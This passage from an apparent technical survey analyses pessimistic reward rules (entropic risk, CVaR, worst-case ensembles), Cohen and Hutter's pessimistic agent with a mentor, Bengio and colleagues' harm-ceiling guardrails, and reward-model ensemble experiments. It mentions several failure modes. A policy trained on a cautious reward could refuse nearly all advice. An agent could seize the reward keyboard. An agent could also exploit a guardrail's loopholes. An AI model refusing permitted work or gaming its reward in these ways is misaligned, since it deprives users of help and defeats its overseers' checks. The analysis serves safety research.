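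The pessimist's bound contains only the uncertainty about the best action. A learner who takes the highest estimate has a bound of Γ(a*) + Γ(â), which also includes the uncertainty about the action it chose. If the best answer to a question has an error bar of 0.1 and a thousand exotic answers have error bars of 2, the pessimist loses at most 0.2, while the other learner may lose 2.1. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in a class of problems with linear structure, pessimism's worst-case performance matches the theoretical limit for any method, up to factors that depend on the dimension and the number of steps. This result concerns the hardest problems, and a less cautious learner may well do better on ordinary ones.

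Others have applied the idea to language models. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, sample several answers, pick the one with the highest lower confidence bound, and prove that the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of human comparisons. Their proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proves that its worst-case ensemble needs data that cover one good policy well, whereas ordinary DPO needs data that cover the whole range of policies it might choose. This proof assumes finite lists of prompts and responses.

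Consequence predictors fit the assumptions behind these results poorly. Jin and colleagues require that the recorded outcomes come from the real environment, but simulated outcomes come from the predictor. Drawing a thousand of them narrows the error bar around the predictor's estimate, which may still be wrong. The theorem also requires error bars wide enough to cover the true values of all responses at once. Suppose a predictor scores an answer at +1 with an error bar of 0.1, but the answer has a one-in-ten chance of −5, so its true value is 0.4. That value falls outside the error bar, so the guarantee no longer holds. A response whose error bar is too narrow also has an inflated lower bound, which makes it more likely to be selected, so the curse reappears in the error bars.

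### An opponent who pays to shift the odds

A lower confidence bound leaves open how much to subtract. Hahami and colleagues derive an answer. They start with p, the distribution of possible rewards for one response, and imagine an opponent who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q. The opponent wants a low average reward but pays a fee for moving away from p, equal to β times the KL divergence. The cautious reward is the best the opponent can achieve:

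r̃ = minimum over Q of { average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p) }.

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another can't help the opponent, so r + β log(Q/p) has to be the same for every outcome. This gives

Q*(r) ∝ p(r) × exp(−r/β),

which is p with extra weight on low rewards. Write C for the average of exp(−r/β) under p, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then log(Q*/p) = −r/β − log C, so the fee equals −(the average of r under Q*) − β log C. Adding the average reward back in cancels the first term, and what remains is

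r̃ = −β log( average of exp(−r/β) under p ),

the entropic risk.

Answer A from the opening section has nine outcomes of +1 and one of −5. At β = 1, the opponent raises the probability of −5 from 10% to 98%. The average reward under these odds is −4.87, and adding the penalty of 2.15 for changing the probabilities gives a total of −2.72.

The three rules from reward-model ensembles follow from this formula. If β is very large, the opponent can't afford to move and the reward is the mean. If β is close to zero, moving is free and the reward is the worst case. For values in between, the formula expands into a series,

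r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ a measure of lopsidedness, negative when the long tail is on the bad side. For a normal distribution every term after the variance is zero. The variance penalty is then exactly right, with weight λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues offer this as a principled default, with β set to the KL weight that the training already uses. A KL weight of 0.1 would give λ = 5, ten times the λ of 0.5 in the opening section's table.

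Predicted harms are rarely normal. For answer A, the exact formula and the normal approximation part company quickly. The table uses the variance of A's distribution, 3.24, instead of the opening section's 3.6, which is the estimate from a sample of ten:

| β | Entropic risk | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| 0.25 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| 0.1 | −4.8 | −15.8 |

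At β = 1 the approximation is too lenient, because the variance doesn't depend on which side the tail is on. For any β under 0.3, including β = 0.25, it falls below −5, the worst outcome on the list. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the predicted rewards could justify such a score. They suggest adding more terms of the series for moderately lopsided distributions, but this doesn't fix the example, because the series doesn't converge for this answer when β is below about 1.6. At β = 1 the third term moves the approximation to about −4 and the fourth to about −6, while the true value is −2.7.

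They still recommend the normal approximation for small ensembles, since the exact formula at a small β depends almost entirely on the lowest score. The approximation seems reasonable for reward models whose scores are spread fairly evenly around a middle value, but it is a poor fit for predicted consequences, where the harm is in one tail.

### Averaging the worst share

CVaR depends on a threshold called the *value at risk*, or VaR, the level at or below which roughly the worst share α of outcomes fall. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, stress that CVaR measures dangers beyond VaR. For Answer A, VaR at 20% is +1 whether the bad outcome is −5 or −5,000, but CVaR falls from −2 to about −2,500.

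Training on CVaR looks awkward, because the threshold moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way to calculate the threshold and optimise the tail average simultaneously. They wrote it for losses on investment portfolios. For rewards it becomes

CVaR_α(Z) = maximum over η of { η − (1/α) × average of max(η − Z, 0) },

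where Z is the uncertain reward and η a trial threshold. Raising η adds to the first term, but it also increases the charge for every outcome below η, multiplied by 1/α. For answer A with α = 0.2, η = 0 gives 0 − 5 × (0.1 × 5) = −2.5, η = 1 gives 1 − 5 × (0.1 × 6) = −2, and η = 2 gives −6. The maximum is −2, at η = 1. The best η is the VaR, and the value there is the CVaR.

The expression in braces is an average, so a developer can estimate it by sampling and adjust η by gradient steps alongside the policy. Liu and colleagues do this with a small network that predicts η for each prompt and risk level. Their Z is the score of a sampled response. If the formula were applied to consequences, Z would be the value of a response's predicted outcome, and each response would need its own η. With η at 1, an outcome of +1 scores 1, while an outcome of −5 falls 6 below η and scores 1 − 5 × 6 = −29.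 CVaR therefore works like an asymmetric penalty whose zero point adapts to the response. A developer who already has a good η needs only one simulated outcome per response, but learning η takes many simulated outcomes.

CVaR also works with heavy tails, where extreme losses become rarer only slowly. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−1.5), for any x above 1. The average loss is 3, but the variance is infinite, and so is the average of exp(loss/β) for every β. The variance penalty and entropic risk therefore both give a reward of minus infinity, however mild the developer makes them. CVaR is finite whenever the average loss is, and over the worst 1% it gives a loss of about 65. In practice, the developer estimates the reward from a finite sample, so it is finite under all three methods, but under the variance penalty and entropic risk it depends mainly on the single worst draw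 and tends to sink as the developer takes more draws. Hahami and colleagues describe CVaR as the more robust choice here, although the worst 1% of 100 draws is also a single draw.

The two rules respond very differently to small probabilities. This table scores an answer that is worth +1 except for some chance of −5:

| Chance of −5 | Mean | CVaR (worst 20%) | Entropic, β = 1 | Entropic, β = 0.1 |
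|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −4.8 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.70 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −4.1 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −3.6 |
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The opponent incurs a penalty of β log(1/q) for making an outcome of probability q certain. At β = 0.1, the penalty for a one-in-a-million disaster is only 1.4, so the opponent makes the disaster certain. Almost any practical advice carries a similarly small chance of harm, such as from an allergy or a misread instruction, so a policy trained this way on accurate probabilities would refuse nearly everything. If the predictor rounds the one in a million down to zero, the penalty becomes infinite and the reward jumps from −3.6 to +1. Tying β to the KL weight thus makes the reward depend on the difference between one in a million and zero, which few predictors could judge reliably. CVaR at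 20% has the opposite weakness, since harms rarer than one in a thousand barely change it unless they are enormous.

### Estimating the discount from a few predictions

All these formulas assume that the developer knows p. Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance estimated from K ensemble members has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. Reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members. Developers don't train 201 reward models, but they can draw 201 simulated outcomes from one predictor, so they can measure outcome uncertainty much more precisely than model uncertainty.

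The 71% also assumes normal errors. For answer A, the relative error of the variance estimate is about 120%, even with a perfect predictor. In 59% of cases, five draws miss the −5 and the estimated variance is zero. In another 33%, they include it once and the estimate is 7.2. The true variance is 3.24. The exact entropic formula does no better on so few draws. Hahami and colleagues prove that its estimate is too high on average, which means too little caution. For answer A at β = 1, five draws give −0.9 on average, against a true value of −2.7.

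### The case against discounting

Some theorists would reject the whole exercise. The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so a developer who is unsure of the reward and simply averages over the possibilities gets the mean, with no discount. Hahami and colleagues give a second Bayesian argument that goes further. It treats "this response succeeds" as a random event with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and asks which responses are likely given a success. Averaging over the uncertain r yields an effective reward of

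β log( average of exp(r/β) ),

which is never below the mean. For answer A at β = 1 it is 0.89, close to the best outcome. The same uncertainty that costs A more than 3 points under entropic risk earns it half a point here. Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal treatment under their success model when robustness is no concern, which is quite a concession in a paper about pessimism.

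Discounting for risk may also count harms twice. In the pages that Ben-Haim reproduces, Smith and Winkler allow an option's "true value" to be an expected *utility*, which already reflects how bad each outcome is for the people concerned. Suppose a developer sets the harm at −5 after learning that people would accept at most a one-in-six chance of it to get the +1. Under the mean, the policy gives the advice up to that risk. Under CVaR at 20%, it refuses, at a value of 0, once the risk passes one in thirty. Under entropic risk with β = 1, the limit is about one in 234. The policy is then far more cautious than the people it serves, and the developer can't easily see this because −5 still looks like the right value for the harm.

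The objection is stronger at scale. If a million users follow answer A and their results are independent, the total is about 400,000, give or take 1,800. For a developer looking at the whole population, chance hardly matters. A rule that subtracts for chance at the level of a single user therefore doesn't protect against a bad total. It only gives harm more weight, which the developer could do openly by changing the −5.

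The objection is weaker when outcomes aren't measured in utility. Liang and colleagues score a purchase by price, which may well understate how much a customer minds a loss. Entropic risk is the average of the utility function −exp(−r/β), converted back into reward units, so applying it to money counts the harm only once.

### What selection adds

The arguments for using the mean assume that the predictor's probabilities are correct, or at least that nothing has selected for their errors. Training does select for them, and the effect can be calculated exactly for the exponential form of the RLHF solution, in which the policy weights each response by exp(r/β). Suppose there are two kinds of response, with many examples of each, and all have the same true reward. The predictor scores the first kind perfectly and the second with independent normal errors of standard deviation s. Overrated responses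 gain more weight than underrated ones lose, so the total odds of the second kind rise by a factor of exp(s²/(2β²)). Adding a bonus of s²/(2β) to the reward of every response of the second kind would have the same effect. With β = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the bonus is 0.45 and the odds rise by a factor of about 90.

The variance penalty with weight 1/(2β) subtracts exactly this bonus. Hahami and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming an opponent, but here it corrects a bias and involves no attitude to risk, so the double-counting objection doesn't apply. Within the noisy kind, the policy still prefers the overrated responses, whose scores exceed their true values by an average of s²/β, or 0.9. The penalty removes only half of that excess.

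This reply justifies a discount for the predictor's error but does not answer the objection to discounts for chance. The two sources of uncertainty need separate treatment. Rigter and colleagues deliberately combine them, so the objection applies to their method wherever the outcome values are utilities. A developer can separate them by first averaging the simulated outcomes within each predictor, then applying the cautious rule only to the averages.

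Suppose answer A leads to a reward of either −5 or +1, and five predictors put the chance of −5 at 0, 0, 10%, 10% and 30%. Pooling them gives 10%, and entropic risk at β = 1 scores the pooled distribution at −2.7. The separated rule first averages within each predictor, which gives 1, 1, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8, and then applies entropic risk to those five numbers, which gives 0.15. The mean is 0.4 in both cases. The separated rule still ranks A below answer B, which scores 0.3, but a little more evidence that the harm is rare would reverse the choice. It also lowers A's score when only three of the five predictors include the harm.

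## Theory: guarantees for agents that assume the worst plausible world model

The most cautious form of the separated rule scores a response by the lowest average that any predictor gives it. For answer A and the five predictors above, that score is −0.8, from the predictor that puts the chance of harm at 30%. The rule is easy to compute, but it treats a poor predictor the same as a good one, and it doesn't protect against a harm that all five leave out. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an ideal version that starts with a vast set of models, weights each by how well it has predicted so far, and assumes the worst of the plausible ones. They prove that such an agent probably won't cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has told it what the catastrophe would be.

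### Planning for the worst plausible world

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *world model* is a rule that gives the probability of every possible next observation and reward, given the action and everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a set of world models and a prior weight for each. After every step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

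To act, it ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until they hold more than a share β of the total. (This β has nothing to do with the KL weight.) It works out each plan's average future reward under every model in that group, counting later rewards for less, and follows the plan whose lowest average is highest:

π_β = the policy π that maximises { minimum over ν in M_β of V_ν(π) },

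where M_β is the group and V_ν(π) is the value of policy π if model ν is right.

Suppose three models hold 90%, 7% and 3% of the belief. A new remedy is worth 0.9 under the leading model, 0.6 under the next and 0 under the last, while the standard remedy is worth 0.5 under all of them. The new remedy's average value, weighted by belief, is about 0.85. With β at 95%, the group contains the top two models and the new remedy's worst case is 0.6, so the agent uses the new remedy. With β at 98%, the last model joins the group and the worst case falls to 0, so the agent uses the standard remedy.

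Within a model, the agent values an even chance of 0 or 1 the same as a certain 0.5, whereas CVaR and entropic risk would value it lower. The agent is cautious only about which model is right, so the objection that a discount for chance counts harm twice doesn't apply. The drawback is that a model the agent gives a 3% probability can determine the choice by itself.

A pessimistic agent avoids actions it is unsure about, so on its own it would never find out whether its doubts were justified. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a *mentor*, a human or a trusted policy that chooses the action on request. At each step the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value of acting like that mentor in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the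 action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is 0, meaning that for every plan there is a plausible world in which it earns nothing.

### Why it avoids causing what has never happened

The safety theorem covers any event E that a computer program can recognise from the history within a set budget of time and memory. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

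the agent never causes E for the first time, at any point in its life, unless the mentor picks the action. Here μ is the true world, w(μ) its prior weight, and c_E a positive constant that depends on E. To keep the probability of failure below δ, a designer sets β above 1 − δ × c_E × w(μ). The designer needs a lower limit on c_E to do this, but never has to describe E to the agent.

The proof uses a twin of the true world model that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The constant c_E is the twin's prior weight divided by the true model's. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so the twin's weight stays at c_E times the true model's. The models outside the group together have less than 1 − β of the total weight, so if the twin has more than that, it must be in the group. Any plan that triggers E next then has a worst-case value of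 0. The agent takes another plan with a positive worst case or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

Misleading data could lower the truth's weight until the twin drops out. By a standard inequality, the probability that the truth's weight ever falls to a fraction f of its starting value is at most f. The twin cannot drop out until that fraction falls to (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)), which gives the theorem.

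The argument depends on each of its assumptions. If the true world isn't in the set, w(μ) is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. If recognising E takes more computation than the budget allows, the set may lack the twin, and then nothing deters the agent. Reward 0 has to be the lowest possible, or the twin wouldn't make E the worst thing that can happen. Cohen and Hutter also assume that real rewards always stay slightly above 0, so that the agent eventually stops finding every plan worthless. The mentor has to be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't restrict the mentor's actions.

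The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, a common choice, and the twin takes 20 bits more than the true world. Then c_E is about one in a million. Even with w(μ) close to 1, a failure probability of 5% requires β to be within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that practice under the mentor could make w(μ) quite large before the agent acts alone. This would not increase c_E, because uneventful practice fits the twin as well as the true world.

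The guarantee also ends once E has happened. In the true world rewards continue after E, which contradicts the twin and removes it. The guarantee therefore gives no special protection against a rare allergic reaction that has already happened to somebody, and most of the harm a chatbot could do by giving ordinary bad advice is of that kind. E can also be good, such as the first cure for a disease. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same probability, an unprecedented event in the budget does not help the agent earn its worst-case reward. A β high enough to rule out a disaster also rules out any new event whose twin has at least as much prior weight as the disaster's twin.

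### Matching the mentor

The performance theorem says that, with probability 1,

lim inf { V_μ(π_β) − V_μ(mentor) } ≥ 0.

In the long run, the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the true world, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to 0.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose that acting like the mentor stays clearly better than following the agent's own plan. The agent then keeps asking the mentor, since the random margin is sometimes small, and repeatedly sees what follows when the mentor acts. The models still in the group all converge to the truth about those consequences, so the worst-case value of imitating the mentor rises to its true value. The agent picks the plan with the highest worst-case value, so its own plan must be worth at least that much, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires that the set of world models include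 the true world and the set of mentor models include the mentor's policy. Otherwise, the agent could keep mispredicting one or the other.

The theorem includes no time bound, so an agent that consults its mentor on nearly every decision for the first million steps would satisfy it. Cohen and Hutter explain that total loss can't be bounded in environments this general, because some contain traps, mistakes that the agent can't undo.

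Language models usually have no mentor available. The natural substitute is to refuse, which is safe but doesn't show the agent what would have happened. Early on, for almost any action, a very pessimistic agent considers some world plausible in which that action is ruinous. It rules out such worlds by watching the mentor act and come to no harm. If refusals replace the mentor, those worlds remain plausible, and the agent can go on refusing indefinitely. How much helpfulness is lost therefore depends heavily on whether somebody supplies demonstrations. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett from 2003, in a simpler setting, which found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful.

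Cohen and Hutter argue only informally about how far the agent would surpass a human mentor. They suggest asking how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. They hesitantly answer "very often", which would leave a 99% pessimistic agent plenty of room to outperform its mentor.

They do prove it for a toy case, which also exposes a weakness in the safety theorem. The mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives ½. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% sure that somebody is favouring heads. E is unlikely with the mentor alone, but with the agent it is certain to happen eventually. Recognising E takes little more than counting, so the safety theorem should cover it, and with β close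 enough to 1 the agent almost certainly doesn't trigger E itself. The mentor therefore almost certainly triggers it, with an ordinary fair flip, after the agent's choices have brought the count close to the threshold. So to avoid a catastrophe, the mentor has to be safe in situations that the agent created, not only when working alone.

### A ceiling on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same idea to a *guardrail*, a check that runs before each action. They leave reward aside and look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm from an action, so that the guardrail can block any action whose bound exceeds a threshold. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. The majority may be wrong, but the committee's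 highest estimate of harm can't be below the correct expert's.

Not every theory deserves a seat. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by their current weight, given the data, and admit a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. (This α measures plausibility and isn't the risk level in CVaR.) Call the admitted theories I_α, the true theory τ*, the data so far D and the proposed action x. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

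P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ maximum over τ in I_α of P(harm | x, τ, D).

The true theory's weight probably never falls below δ times its prior, by the same inequality that Cohen and Hutter use. As long as it doesn't, the true theory is always admitted, so the maximum over admitted theories is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

Suppose five theories have weights of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the probabilities of harm they assign to an action are 0, 0, 10%, 10% and 30%, respectively. The weighted average is 4%. With α at 0.04, all five theories are included, and the ceiling, which is the highest probability of harm among the included theories, is 30%. With α at 0.1, the last theory is excluded and the ceiling falls to 10%. With α at 0.5, only the leading theory remains and the ceiling is 0, which is less cautious than the average.

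The bound holds for every action and every moment at once, so it remains valid when an agent searches thousands of actions for the one with the lowest ceiling, and the search doesn't create an optimizer's curse. This is a stronger guarantee than an error bar that is right for most actions, but it requires exact weights for every theory.

When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule and rely on the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest weight, the theory this rule selects must predict at least as much harm as the true one. The true theory eventually reaches the highest weight as data accumulate, but nobody using the guardrail can tell when that has happened. An agent's data also depend on its own earlier actions, so they are rarely independent.

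### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten binary features, and a hidden list of ten binary values determines which features increase the reward. Pulling an arm returns its average reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a single reward exceeds a limit, set at about the best arm's average reward, the machine explodes, which ends the episode and counts as a death. The best arms are therefore the most dangerous, which is meant to imitate a business where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

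The experiment used 10,000 episodes and several values of the rejection threshold C. The comparison included an ordinary average over theories and a "cheating" guardrail that has access to the true theory.

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True probability | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | Weighted average over all theories | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C, generally less reward than cheating |
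| Ceiling, α near 0 | Highest among many theories | Few deaths and little reward, even at larger C |
| Ceiling, α near 1 | Highest among very few theories | Frequent deaths, with more reward until early deaths reduce it at C = 0.1 |
| Simpler rule | Theory with the highest weight × harm | About as cautious as α near 0 |

With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything. At intermediate values it performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths and sometimes the reverse, so the experiment doesn't show a consistent advantage for the ceiling over averaging.

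A separate test explains the failures at large α. Bengio and colleagues let an agent pull arms at random and compared the ceiling with the true probability of an explosion. Overall, the ceiling was above the true probability more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true probability of 0.5, a large α usually made the ceiling too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, so a developer who checked only how often the ceiling holds across all arms would miss the problem.

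The theorem guarantees little at the values of α where the agent could still act. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so the true one has a prior weight of about 0.001. A 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005, and for α above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The guardrail gave up most of its reward even though its assumptions about the world were correct, the true theory was always in the set, and the computer could update every theory exactly.

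Even a perfect estimate of each action's harm doesn't limit the total harm. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent making 25 pulls, each with a 10% chance of death, dies 93% of the time, which is why the agent with the cheating guardrail died so often at C = 0.1. At 1% per pull, it would still die 22% of the time. A chatbot with a million users needs a limit on the total harm from all its advice, and neither theorem shows how to divide that limit among individual pieces of advice.

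### When the true world is missing from the set

Both guarantees assume that the true model has a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. A coin is fair, but the only two theories considered give heads a probability of p and 1 − p respectively, for some p above ½. As the coin is flipped, each theory's weight comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

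If p = 0.9 and tails is the harm, with a true probability of 50%, each head beyond an equal count multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 theory by 9. With three more heads than tails, the odds are 729 to 1, and at α = 0.01 the agent drops the rival theory. The agent's upper bound on the probability of harm is then 10%. After 100 flips, there is about a 38% chance that the agent is in this position. More data makes the problem worse, because the gap between heads and tails tends to grow, so keeping the rival theory requires an ever smaller α.

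Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the weights still concentrate on whichever theories are closest to the truth. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which averages over all outcomes according to how often they occur, so rare outcomes hardly affect it. If a harm occurs once in a million cases and a theory gives it a probability of one in ten million, it takes about two million observations before the evidence favours the truth by 20 to 1. A theory can therefore be close to the truth by this measure and still understate the probability of a rare harm by a factor of ten.

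Cohen and Hutter propose making the set very large. It could contain every probabilistic model whose predictions a computer program can approximate from below, which would make the assumption harmless in practice, but then the agent can't calculate the weights. They present no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent and say that theirs is feasible only for very simple sets of models. An ensemble of five predictors is a much smaller set. It can take the minimum, as their formula does, but the protection comes from the twins, and five networks trained to predict ordinary outcomes are very unlikely to include a twin for every catastrophe.

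The way harm is recorded also matters. Under one theory, the harm variable might equal 1 when harm occurs, and under another, when somebody records harm. Both make the same predictions until the recording fails, after which the data favour the second. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with α small enough, both theories probably stay in the set of plausible theories until then. If tampering with the records is a harm under the true theory, a guardrail could block the first attempt. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism restrains reward hacking in a similar way. An agent that can't tell whether its reward is the number an operator types or the operator's satisfaction has to judge a plan to seize the keyboard by whichever is less favourable.

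### From a ceiling to a working filter

The best-known proposal for using such estimates is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system trained to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. As a guardrail for other AI systems, one of its uses, it would generate plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Elsewhere the paper describes averaging the probability of harm over the plausible theories. The slot machine example suggests that the choice between these two approaches matters a great deal. The paper concedes that the methods for estimating the weights have worked only on short theories in narrow domains. For the near term it suggests adapting existing language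 models, though it says they are not perfectly reliable.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that compares the predicted probability of harm, p, if an answer is released with the probability if it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a threshold. Unlike a rule that scores every refusal as 0, this accounts for the harm that withholding an answer can cause. But a difference in log-odds depends on the ratio of the odds, not on the absolute increase in probability. Raising the probability of harm from 0.5% to 1% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 40% to 50% adds only 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the smaller increase in probability and allow the larger one.

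The paper's theorem addresses a different danger, a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way over many questions. It bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor by multiplying the share of these predictors among those with a similar training loss by the degree to which training favours them. The paper argues that both quantities are small but doesn't measure them. The standard of safety has also changed since the 2024 bound, which concerns harm in the true world and assumes that the true theory is in the set. The 2026 theorem measures harm by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the available data, and the paper leaves open whether those probabilities would reflect the relevant hazards. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary errors caused by too little data or computation, and a missed tail is usually an error of that sort.

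Using such an estimate as a training reward would make exploitation of its errors a bigger problem than it is when the estimate only filters actions. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper lists among its open problems that a learned risk estimator will be imperfect and that the agent proposing actions may learn to exploit its loopholes. The optimizer's curse doesn't affect the exact ceiling, but it can affect a neural network's approximation of it.

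## Experiments with reward-model ensembles and disagreement penalties

Coste and colleagues (2023) used an ensemble of five reward models, which is far fewer than the safety theorems call for but few enough for a developer to train. They describe their experiments as the first to use such an ensemble to keep a language model from exploiting its reward model. Because nobody knows the true quality of a response, they followed a design by Gao and colleagues in which a much larger "gold" reward model takes the place of human judges. The gold model's scores are treated as the true reward, so an experimenter can see when a policy's measured reward diverges from it.

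### A test with a known answer

The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The policy, which had 1.4 billion parameters, generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs. They then trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, which predicted held-out labels with 60% to 75% accuracy. They trained the five members of each ensemble on identical data and varied only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples.

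Coste and colleagues used the reward models in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks one of n answers from the policy and the policy itself doesn't change. They went up to n = 12,500 for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU-hours. The KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 8.4 at n = 12,500. The second was PPO training for 3,000 steps.

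With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels the plain mean eventually lost ground as n grew, while the worst-case rule and the variance penalty did not. A percentage gain is hard to interpret for a score whose zero may be arbitrary, and win rates are clearer. This table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the ensemble's answer to a single reward model's, with noisy labels:

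| Method and reward-model size | Mean | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The worst-case rule did about as well as the variance penalty, scoring 58.3% with best-of-n at 44 million parameters and 57.9% with PPO at 7 million. Most of the gain in best-of-n comes from averaging five noisy reward models, and the two cautious rules add only 0.4 to 3.6 points. In PPO, they add 7 or 8 points, although the standard deviations are between 3 and 4.

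Coste and colleagues tracked the variance across the ensemble during PPO training, and their results suggest why caution matters more in PPO. When the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean reward, the variance grew about 2.5-fold with noisy labels and almost threefold with clean ones, so the policy was moving towards answers that some members overrated. With a variance penalty (λ = 0.1), the variance grew by about 20% with noisy labels.

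Both cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score during PPO, but neither eliminated it without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty with weight β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and at that weight the policy improved far less. With noisy labels, the best weight for the plain mean was 0.1. At every KL weight, the cautious rules matched or beat the average single model, so over-conservatism caused no measurable loss in this setting. The result held over 10,000 training steps and with 35% of the labels flipped.

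Ensembles of four reward models worked noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model helped little. A reward model's accuracy on held-out data did not predict whether it would be overoptimized, so a developer can't find a safe model by choosing the most accurate one. Among the 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

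### Five pretraining runs

Results with real human preferences are less favorable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether it matters how ensemble members come to differ. They pretrained T5, a language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. One kind of ensemble combined five fine-tunings of the same pretrained copy, as Coste and colleagues had done. The other combined five models from different pretraining runs, which takes much more compute.

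Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so each ensemble member may set its own for every prompt. This doesn't matter when averaging the members' scores, but if one member scores every answer to a prompt 3 points lower than the others, the worst-case rule just uses that member's scores. To fix this, Eisenstein and colleagues first added a small training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

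The 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less, but their scores diverged on the answers that optimisation selects. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts. It gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 2.63, and models from other runs scored them 2.35. The first model therefore overrated its picks by 0.53 relative to the models from other runs, and an ensemble from a single pretraining run would reveal only about half of that.

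The larger differences made better ensembles. For 3-billion-parameter reward models, the next table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the original policy, as judged by a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same preference data.

| Rule | Summaries, one pretraining run | Summaries, five runs | Dialogue, one run | Dialogue, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
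| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Worst case | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

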